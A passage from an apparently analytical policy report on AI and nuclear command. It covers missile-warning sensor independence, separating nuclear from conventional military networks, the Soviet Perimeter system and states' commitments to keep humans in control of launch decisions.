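The algorithm's value would depend on how differently it behaved in real attacks and false alarms. In the earlier example of a crisis, a single detector's alarm was 91% likely to be real. Suppose that the algorithm finds a specific fault behind 80% of false alarms, but also wrongly reports one in 1% of real attacks. When it reports a fault, the chance of an attack falls from 91% to about 11%. When it finds none, the chance rises to about 98%. An algorithm that argued equally well against real and false alarms would leave the chance at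 91%, however persuasive its arguments were. A language model told to argue one side might behave this way.

The training data is a bigger obstacle. Public records describe only a handful of serious false alarms, each with its own cause, and an algorithm trained on them would mainly recognise sun reflections and bad chips. Secret records of minor alarms could help. It might be better to have the program answer specific questions: whether the radar should have detected the missile by now, whether any exercise is running, whether the sun is behind the target, and whether two reports come from the same sensor. The answers can be checked, and a computer could go through the questions in seconds.

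A program that checks the fusion model for faults would need its own access to the raw sensor data, since it would share the model's errors if it saw only the model's output. An enemy who knew which signs made the program suspect a fault could try to produce them during a real attack. The program should therefore name a piece of evidence for officers to examine, and its verdict alone should not cancel an alarm.

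### What waiting for the radar costs

Radars may not confirm a missile on a thirty-minute flight until about halfway through, and AI can do little to shorten that wait. Officers can use most of the wait to examine the satellite data, call the conference and brief the President. Firing as early as possible also gains little, because a missile that leaves its silo with two minutes to spare survives just as surely as one that leaves with ten. Waiting for confirmation mainly limits the time for the decision itself, which has to fit into the roughly eight minutes between the radar report and the last moment to launch.

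Sankaran puts the shortest missile flight times at eight minutes. If launching a response takes about seven, a President would have one minute left even without waiting for a second sensor. Dropping the requirement for a second sensor would not make launch on warning workable in that case.

Weapons that glide and manoeuvre at lower altitudes pose a harder problem because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine explains, the curve of the Earth can hide them from ground radars. A radar at sea level can in principle detect an object 1,000 km up from about 3,400 km away, but an object at 50 km only from about 800 km. At five kilometres a second, the lower object would arrive less than three minutes after detection, so a state that needs seven minutes to launch could not wait for radar confirmation.

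A clear radar screen would also be weaker evidence that an alarm was false. In earlier false alarms, radars that detected nothing reassured officers. But officers who believed that the enemy had fired gliding weapons would expect the radars to detect nothing until the last few minutes.

The United States is responding with a network of many low-orbit satellites that should track such weapons for longer. According to GAO, the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion on the network through fiscal year 2029. But these satellites too rely on infrared. A second infrared satellite can correct some of the first one's errors, as in stereo coverage, but it cannot replace a different kind of sensor. Radars closer to the launch sites or on aircraft might restore some of the lost independence, though they would be exposed to attack.

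Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop warned that AI meant to give leaders more time could have the reverse effect, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions. They also noted that governments can gain time in other ways, including by changing nuclear doctrine, and that the United States had no agreed method for comparing those options with AI. For missile warning, the comparison would be fairly simple, because a policy of not firing before warheads land would gain many minutes, whereas faster software would gain seconds. The policy would also let leaders wait for the American sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which could confirm an attack beyond doubt. A country that adopted the policy would have to accept that it might lose its silo-based missiles.

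### Russia and China

Russia has capable radars but has had trouble keeping warning satellites in orbit. The National Academy of Sciences committees reported that Russia's satellite system stopped working in 2014 and that Moscow planned to rebuild it. With radars alone, Russian leaders would have had about half the warning time and no second kind of sensor to check an alarm against. In 1995, Russian satellites showed no launches from American silos, which was probably one reason the alarm over a Norwegian research rocket ended peacefully.

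The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports that Russia has warning satellites again. It also describes a Russian space industry in decline, with 17 launches in 2025, compared with an annual average of more than 26 between 1995 and 2015. This suggests that Russia would be slow to replace any warning satellites that failed, though it does not show how well the new ones work.

Dependence on radar also prolongs the fear of 1995 that a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could blind the radars. Slides by Postol (2022), who helped reconstruct the 1983 alarm, describe how X-rays and gamma rays from the explosion would strip electrons from the air at 60 to 80 km, creating a layer that would absorb the radar's signal. A Russian commander without good satellites might therefore interpret even a sudden loss of radar data as the start of an attack.

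China is building a missile-warning system that uses both satellites and radars. The latest official American assessment, the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), concludes that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", a policy similar to launch on warning, according to a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The Heritage Foundation, drawing on official assessments, reports that China probably added two infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and that such satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds. The Pentagon estimates that an alert could reach a command centre within three to four minutes and that large radars could probably track the missile while it was still thousands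 of kilometres away. China has also probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, and in December 2024 it fired several long-range missiles in quick succession.

China seems to have the sensors for independent confirmation, but it is much less clear whether its officers must wait for two kinds of sensor to agree. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* identifies two trends that could weaken such a rule: Chinese interest in fusing data from different kinds of sensor, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It also judges that China is unlikely to automate retaliation. Saltini and colleagues add that China, with less Cold War equipment to replace, can adopt modern technology faster than the United States or Russia. It could therefore have a fully merged system sooner. The American FORGE programme is moving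 in the same direction, so the risk is not limited to China.

Russia most needs reliable early-warning satellites. China would benefit from a firm rule that its satellite and radar programs reach separate conclusions before anyone combines them, and it could adopt one easily while its system is still new. The United States has both kinds of sensor and long experience of comparing them, so its main task is to keep the two independent as it modernises.

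International agreements in this area mostly concern launches. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile launches, and Russia and China made a similar agreement in 2009. Notification can prevent an alarm over a planned test, but it cannot correct a sensor that falsely reports a launch. Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their procedures for handling warnings, which would reveal whether a rival requires two kinds of sensor without revealing the sensors' weaknesses in detail. Governments may still refuse, because an enemy that knew the rule would know which sensor to attack.

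The National Academy of Sciences committees considered having the United States and Russia share the data itself. Russia's radars are well placed to track missiles from the Middle East, while the United States has more satellites. In one hypothetical case, an upgraded Russian radar at Armavir could track a missile fired from Iran at Washington, starting three minutes after launch, while the missile was outside American and NATO radar coverage. Russian data would be an unusually good check on an American alarm because the two countries' systems share no software, training data or links. But neither government would trust the other's data during a crisis between them, so the exchange would be most useful for a launch by a third country.

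## Keeping nuclear command networks apart from conventional ones

Independent sensors help officers recognise a false alarm that begins inside the warning system, but errors can also come from outside it. Conventional military networks are far more numerous than nuclear ones, more people have access to them, and armed forces are adding AI to them faster. If they are connected to nuclear command, a false AI conclusion could appear on a missile-warning display, or an intruder could move from a poorly guarded conventional computer to the links that carry launch orders. Network isolation aims to close such routes.

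### Gaps, one-way links and filters

Engineers can separate two networks in several ways, which block different things:

| Arrangement | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Physical gap | Remote intruders, and errors that spread automatically | Whatever people carry across on drives, on paper or in their heads |
| One-way link out of the nuclear network | Anything trying to enter over that link | Copies of the nuclear network's data, including its errors |
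| One-way link into the nuclear network | Secrets leaking out over that link | False reports and malicious files |
| Filtered link | Messages that break the filter's rules | False messages in the correct form |
| Separate software on shared equipment | Most errors in one program that would affect another | Failures of the shared hardware, power supply or dividing software |

In 1980 NORAD opened a test site that was physically separate from its live warning system, so exercise data could not reach the live displays as it had in 1979. But people still have to bring software updates and intelligence into an isolated network, which can let malware in. William Lynn, then Deputy Defense Secretary, disclosed in 2010 that malware had entered classified American military networks in 2008 after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East.

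A one-way link can have a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no data can travel back. Such a link lets nuclear warning satellites share data safely with conventional forces. A one-way link into the nuclear network protects that network's secrets but does not block false reports. An officer who receives a strange report also cannot use the link to ask which sensor produced it.

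A filter checks each message against rules before passing it on. One that accepts only numerical measurements will keep out a chatbot's prose, but it can let through a false missile track from an AI program, because the track has the same fields as a real one. The faulty warnings of June 1980 were also correctly formatted, with only a few wrong digits. A digital signature can prove which computer sent a message, but not that the message is true.

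Running separate nuclear and conventional software on shared equipment is cheaper than giving each network its own equipment, but it makes both networks depend on the same parts. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's data. A failed power supply, or a bad update to the software that keeps the programs separate, could stop nuclear and conventional programs at once.

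### The plan to connect nuclear command with JADC2

American plans are moving towards connecting nuclear and conventional command networks more closely. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services, which have traditionally relied on their own networks. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) makes integration with nuclear command one of its five lines of effort, but devotes a single sentence to it, in which the department promises to collaborate and integrate "where appropriate". Breaking Defense (2022) called the lack of detail unsurprising because nearly everything about nuclear command is highly classified.

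Officials have been more open about their reasons for linking the two networks. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in 2022 that conventional networks could give nuclear command extra routes for its messages, according to C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022). An article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, quotes him as also testifying that nuclear bombers need some shared communications to know where other aircraft are, and that the country could not afford two completely separate systems.

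Richard also said of full separation that "we never have, and we will never be able to achieve that". But Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer responsible for nuclear matters, told an interviewer that the nuclear system was completely separate when he was a lieutenant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said the military could then put an expensive satellite into high orbit and stop worrying about it, because no enemy could reach it.

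They may have been thinking of different equipment. Some communications links could serve nuclear forces alone. But bombers have always shared the sky with other aircraft, and by 1991 the warning satellites were detecting Iraq's conventional Scuds. Complete isolation would therefore mean building something new, at least for sensors and aircraft.

By 2026 the public record showed large sums for new nuclear command equipment but no finished connection to JADC2. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that replacing the old systems would cost $77 billion between 2019 and 2028. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the main replacements, including command aircraft, infrared satellites and a communications constellation called Evolved Strategic SATCOM, but no link to JADC2. The Air Force has also planned about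 $68 million of research into using commercial technology for nuclear command.

JADC2 costs billions of dollars, but the spending is spread over so many programmes that C4ISRNET could not give an exact total. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that in 2025 the congressional auditors at GAO recommended a framework to guide JADC2 investments and measure progress. The Pentagon apparently still had no good way to measure that progress three years after publishing its JADC2 strategy.

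The new communications satellites suggest that the Pentagon does not intend a complete merger. Evolved Strategic SATCOM is for nuclear command, while the Transport Layer, a separate network in low orbit, will be the backbone of JADC2. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Breaking Defense (2020) that JADC2 and nuclear command were "intertwined". Klare reports that Hyten also said some parts of nuclear command would have to stay separate. The government has not published which parts, the most important detail for judging the plan.

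### What officials say about AI

Gebara expects "a lot less automation" in nuclear command than in JADC2. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, who followed Richard at Strategic Command, telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to people. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, on military AI more broadly. He said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly, including for command and control, will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". Correll also wants AI to preserve human judgement and lower the risk of miscalculation.

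A 2024 US defence law, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order came from the command authorities. The law does not specify which data links would breach that policy.

Sources also disagree about how much AI nuclear command systems already contain. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into these systems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop that year said the systems already used AI, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The disagreement is probably about the definition of AI, since the workshop counted older rule-based programs. A rule to keep AI out of nuclear networks would be hard to apply without a definition of the software it covered.

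JADC2 depends heavily on newer kinds of AI. Its strategy calls for machine learning to speed up commanders' decisions, and for machines to extract and process data directly from sensors, so that American forces can act faster than an enemy. This makes sense for conventional air defence, where missing a real drone may lead to more deaths than chasing a false one. Nuclear command has to weigh the two errors differently. If a nuclear warning system uses a conventional program's classifications, it also takes on that program's tolerance for false alarms. A link that carried only the sensors' measurements would avoid this, because the nuclear network could apply its own, stricter tests.

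### Golden Dome's shared sensors

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, will bring missile defence and nuclear warning closer together. According to Cortino and Murphy, early-warning satellites and radars are already the core of American missile defence, and they detect both nuclear and conventional launches. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll wrote that Strategic Command and Space Command were working together on Golden Dome's critical requirements. These include "Integrated Threat Warning Attack Assessment", the American process for detecting an attack and judging what it is.

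The shared sensors could improve nuclear warning, especially if new satellites track gliding weapons that ground radars detect only late. They could also mislead officers in a new way. If a false track reached both the warning centre and the Golden Dome defence system, and Golden Dome fired interceptors at it, officers might take the firing as confirmation that the missile was real, even though both systems had relied on the same data. The warning centre would need to know which sensors had triggered the interceptors before treating their launch as evidence of an attack.

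Some of the low-orbit satellites may also be vulnerable to the same nuclear explosion in space. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Space Development Agency, which is building a large network for communications and missile tracking, did not plan to harden its satellites against such an explosion. An Atlantic Council report cited in the article estimates that one could disable most unhardened low-orbit satellites within weeks to months. That would be too slow to blind the United States during a half-hour missile attack, but in a longer war it could disable both conventional communications and part of the nuclear warning system. The existing infrared warning satellites are in much higher orbits, and this risk is a good reason to keep satellites there.

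### Acton's entanglement argument

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in a 2018 article in *International Security* that a conventional war could turn nuclear because nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases. An attack or error that affects one force therefore also affects the other, a problem Acton calls entanglement.

In a war with the United States, China might attack American warning satellites because they help missile defences stop its conventional missiles. The United States would then lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack. It could not know China's motive, and a state planning a nuclear strike would also want to disable those satellites first. American leaders might put nuclear forces on alert or threaten to use them, which China might read as preparation for an attack.

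Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning", but he thinks escalation is possible even if leaders understand the motive correctly. A government might fear it is losing the means to limit the damage of a later nuclear war, or to retaliate at all, and feel pressure to act while it still can.

Network isolation does not solve this problem, because a warning satellite that shares its data through a perfect one-way link is still useful to conventional forces and therefore still a target. To remove the entanglement, a state would have to give conventional forces their own satellites and persuade its enemies that it had done so. Having many satellites may be more practical, since losing a few would then matter less. Entanglement might also deter some attacks, because an enemy may leave a satellite alone if it knows the satellite has a nuclear role. But a government that relied on this would risk the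 enemy not knowing about that role or attacking anyway.

Cortino and Murphy warn that a state could mistake an AI-enabled cyberattack on part of its nuclear command for an attempt to disable its forces, and might blame the wrong attacker. Klare describes a Russian command centre, opened in 2014, that gathers information for both nuclear and conventional operations. An intruder looking for conventional war plans in such a centre could easily come across nuclear ones.

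States have agreed to very little that would help. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of any signs of interference with their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. The New START arms treaty barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used to verify compliance, but it expired in February 2026.

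### The attacks on Russian radars in 2024

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones reportedly hit an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite photographs showed damage. Days later, another drone reportedly targeted a warning radar near Orsk, well over 1,000 km from Ukraine, though it is unclear whether the radar was damaged.

The Washington Post reported that American officials had told Ukraine they were worried. One said that Russia had not used these radars in the war and might think Ukraine was attacking its nuclear deterrent. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia did use them to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles. Distance partly supports the Ukrainian claim for the radar at Armavir. It is about 600 km from Crimea, where Ukraine was using American ballistic missiles, which is close enough to detect a missile 50 km up but too far to detect low-flying drones.

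This dispute fits the first part of Acton's argument well. The attacker said it had a conventional reason for hitting a radar with a nuclear role, and outsiders could not easily check the claim. Russia's published doctrine also listed attacks on sites essential to nuclear retaliation among the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that it mistook the drones for the start of a nuclear attack. This is only weak evidence against Acton's argument, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to clear a path for. Russia also had other radars, and Armavir looks south, away from the main routes of American land-based missiles. An American attack on several of Russia's northern radars would be a much harder test. Russia has also made a case like Ukraine's more dangerous since then, by revising its doctrine in November 2024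 to treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack.

Targeting software could repeat the mistake without anyone intending a nuclear signal. A program that ranks radars by their value to enemy air defence could select one that also has a nuclear role if nobody had marked it in the database. Armed forces could keep a list of targets with nuclear roles and require senior approval to strike any of them. They would have to compile the list from incomplete intelligence and would sometimes have to leave a useful conventional target alone.

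### What isolation costs

Connections can spread errors, but they can also carry corrections, as the direct sensor links did in November 1979. A President cut off from conventional networks might not learn that a suspicious missile movement was part of an exercise. This is a strong argument for keeping some links, but not for connecting everything. Sensor data and exercise schedules help people check a warning, whereas an AI program's finished assessment may only give them another unchecked conclusion.

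Isolation also slows repair, because engineers can't diagnose a fault remotely and somebody has to bring in each software correction by hand. American nuclear command has around 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. If many of them share a dangerous flaw, some will keep running the faulty version while staff fix the others. The delay has one advantage, since a bad update also spreads slowly and engineers may notice the damage before it reaches every site.

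Isolation can become an excuse for leaving old equipment in place. Hyten called the nuclear command system "robust, resilient, and ancient" when he led Strategic Command, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List* reports that parts of it dated from the 1960s. Much of the equipment is too old to run modern AI, as the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted, and this has provided some accidental protection. But old parts fail, and few people still know how to repair them.

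The replacements will remove this accidental protection. Cortino and Murphy write that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications to "internet-like networks" and digital services that may be unproven under attack. The easiest time to decide which links to leave out is before engineers build the new systems. Many of these systems are still years away, and the next airborne command post, the E-4C, is expected to enter service only in the mid to late 2030s.

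The hardest objection to answer is that people can carry false information, such as the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship, across any gap between the networks. If a filter blocks 99% of false conventional reports, but staff repeat 5% of them in conversations or briefings on the nuclear side, about 6% will still get through. A perfect filter would only lower that to 5%. Past a certain point, money would be better spent on checking what people bring in.

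### Fail-safe reviews

Keeping the networks apart also requires finding connections that nobody planned. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of whether its nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In September 2026 the organisation argued that new reviews must account for AI, because older ones assumed that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central to decisions.

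Such a review complements isolation because it can also cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting outside the nuclear networks. For example, reviewers could plant a marked false report in a conventional network during an exercise and check whether its conclusion reached the officers playing the nuclear staff. If it did, they could trace whether it travelled over a data link or by word of mouth. They would need a separate training system so that the report could not cause a real alarm.

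A review would be more useful with a standard to measure against. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable risk of accidental nuclear launch, such as one in 10 million per year, an approach borrowed from civil nuclear power. By 1986 American regulators had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The launch limit would be only ten times stricter, although a nuclear war could do far more than ten times the damage.

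Under this method, analysts start with an error, such as an AI program reporting a threat that does not exist, and estimate the chance that each safeguard misses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conventional AI programs produce 100 such reports a year, that automatic checks miss 1% of them, and that officers miss 1% of those that get past the checks. One false report would then reach national leaders every 100 years on average. To meet the limit, leaders could launch in response to no more than one in 100,000 of the false reports that reached them. If a filter stopped 99% of the false reports before they entered the nuclear network, that maximum would rise to one in 1,000.

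The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a convincing false report could get past all of them. A state also could not confirm the result from experience, because it would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95% confidence that it had met the limit. Saltini and Pan accept that a confident estimate may be impossible, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that commitments such as human control are not enough by themselves.

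For the analysis, reviewers would also have to list every route by which a false report could affect a decision, and the safeguard that covers each one. Governments would keep most of this secret because attackers could use it. But a state does not need a treaty or its rivals' cooperation to carry out a review, and it could tell other governments that it had done one, and who conducted it, without revealing the weak points.

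## Keeping the launch decision with people

Independent sensors and isolated networks can reduce how many false reports reach national leaders. Reserving the launch decision for people is supposed to keep the remaining false reports from causing a launch. The Soviet Union came close to handing part of that decision to a machine when it built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The system was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would be launched even if an American strike had killed the leadership.

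### Perimeter

Officials first had to switch the system on, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated that as a sign that the leaders were dead and gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

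According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a wiki for radio hobbyists, the system shut down if the link to the General Staff still worked and no more signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour. The assumption was that somebody was still alive to order retaliation. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, three duty officers waited in the bunker. An order from there would have launched command missiles, rockets that broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles in their silos, even if the silo crews were dead.

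In these accounts, Perimeter controlled when the bunker crew received launch authority, but the crew decided whether to use it. The system was therefore only partly automatic, unlike the doomsday machine in popular retellings.

The main witness is Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces and General Staff. A column in West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that he visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, and that a handful of duty officers there might have had to decide on a retaliatory strike. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* traces the best-known article on Perimeter, in Wired magazine, to an interview with him. Schwartz and Horowitz cite that article, and the wiki's description appears to come from it too. The accounts therefore agree partly because they rely on the same witness.

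The details of Perimeter are less certain. Beudot lists light sensors where Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation sensors, and the length of the waiting period is an estimate. Outsiders cannot check whether Russia still operates the system or whether a crew would still make the final decision.

### For and against delegating a launch

Launch on warning puts pressure on leaders because they may die, or lose their missiles, before they can respond. Russian Defense Policy, a blog, relays a Russian writer's imagined account of such a warning. The duty officer wonders whether he is seeing a malfunction or a war, and the leaders try the hotline, but the American president is playing golf or perhaps hiding in his bunker. Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Perimeter also required stronger evidence than a warning centre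 does, because it relied on detecting nuclear explosions instead of missiles in flight. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would not have met its conditions.

Yarynich later said that keeping Perimeter secret was utter stupidity, since a retaliatory system can deter only an enemy who knows about it. He was right about deterrence, but the system could have calmed Soviet leaders even while it was secret. The public accounts describe no occasion when a leader waited because of it, so whether it had that effect is unknown.

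The United States has also delegated launch authority, but to people. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so for various circumstances. In 2019, the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that their country might need an automated, AI-based response system because newer weapons leave too little time to react.

Delegating the launch decision is dangerous because fewer checks can catch an error. If Perimeter's sensors or links failed, no President, General Staff or emergency conference would review the fault before it reached the bunker crew. Treating a lost link as a sign that the leaders are dead also resembles Patriot's mistake in 2003, when its rules counted a missing radio reply as evidence of a hostile missile. Even if every sensor worked, an accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead near Moscow could have met all of Perimeter's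 conditions, and the crew would have had to suspect an accident without anyone to consult.

Invented numbers can illustrate how reliable such a system has to be. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches a country's leaders once in ten years, they would launch on one in 1,000 of these alarms, and a backup like Perimeter cuts that chance to one in 10,000. The backup then prevents about nine mistaken launches per 100,000 years. Suppose also that its crew would launch in half the cases where its launch conditions were falsely met. The backup would then reduce the total risk only if such cases happened less than once in about 5,600 years. Without a crew, the limit would be once in about 11,000 years, and no state could test a system long enough to confirm either rate.

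### Threatening an automatic launch

A government might also automate a launch to frighten an enemy. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel is likely to win, because the other driver knows the first can no longer swerve. Automation could make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way, because a leader might be bluffing, but a computer set to fire under certain conditions would do so regardless of the consequences.

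Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike if NATO did so. In some versions he kept control of the launch, and in others an AI system would fire automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

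The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public. Some read about the automated threat, and others read that Putin would decide. The first group thought a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed the line, and an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of the second group.

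The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 Members of Parliament. They put the chance of a nuclear strike at 39% under the automated threat and 38.5% under the other, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Even so, their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or thought a retreat from it would be easier to explain to voters.

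The nine-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, so the result needs repeating. All the participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and an enemy who suspected a hidden override might not believe the threat. The imagined system was also far more aggressive than Perimeter, since it would have started a nuclear war in response to conventional weapons. The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that a state trying to coerce others could see some advantage in automation. They do not show that any leader would accept the loss of control, and Schwartz and Horowitz advise against such systems.

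Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise not to automate. They think automation could appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, which might have both a reason to threaten and a reason to fear a first strike.

### What governments have promised

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise by nuclear-armed states. In a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised to keep people in charge of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI. Two months earlier, Britain's defence AI strategy had promised to keep human political control of the country's nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI.

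The American nuclear policy review that October contained nearly the same sentence as the joint paper. Chris McGuire, a former official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that when he suggested in 2021 ruling out AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon staff found the idea weird. He thinks the commitment got into the review almost because they had bigger worries. The State Department then put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI, which it hoped other countries would sign, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

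In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment is narrower than the 2022 wording because it leaves out the actions that inform a decision. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, though both governments had published the same sentence. China widened its position a year later, calling in a white paper for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control.

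In section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey of national commitments last reviewed in July 2026, lists no such provision in a later defence act, but it records that the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions.

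In December 2024, Russia told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on weapons with AI, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, it stated that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest leadership. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, might meet the condition of human involvement, since officers would make the launch decision, but it fits poorly with oversight by the highest leadership because it was built for use when those leaders were dead.

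India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first directly addressed AI in nuclear command in 2025, with a resolution proposed by Mexico, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demands that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies.

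The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Britain, France and the United States rejected a text that cited their own earlier statements, which suggests that they objected to something other than the basic principle.

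The recorded American objection is to a separate resolution on military AI in general, which the United States supported in 2024 but opposed in 2025. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation argued the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Russia had already opposed the general resolution in 2024, when only North Korea voted with it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

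The nuclear resolution suggests further reasons. Its demand covers whole command systems, including early warning, where the nuclear powers want to use AI. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful for detecting attacks. The resolution does not ban AI in these systems, but a government could fear that "control and oversight" would lead to a ban. The resolution also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a statement nuclear-armed states rarely like to endorse.

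The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. That October, India told the disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India had abstained on the 2025 resolution, so it too seems to accept the principle more readily than the resolution's text. In December, at a review conference for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states called for full human control of those weapons and warned against AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

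### How far the agreement goes

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people should control nuclear weapons or decisions about them. Even rivals that agree on little else share the view that a computer should not decide to start a nuclear war. There is much less consensus about everything that happens before that decision.

| Text | What people must control | Does it reach detection and advice? |
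|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Yes, if an action counts as "critical" |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Carrying out the President's decisions | The quoted clause does not |
| Russian report, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Possibly, but the wording is vague |
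| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Yes |

None of these passages requires states to keep nuclear networks apart from conventional ones. The General Assembly's resolution covers the networks, but a state could comply with its wording by having people supervise a fully connected system.

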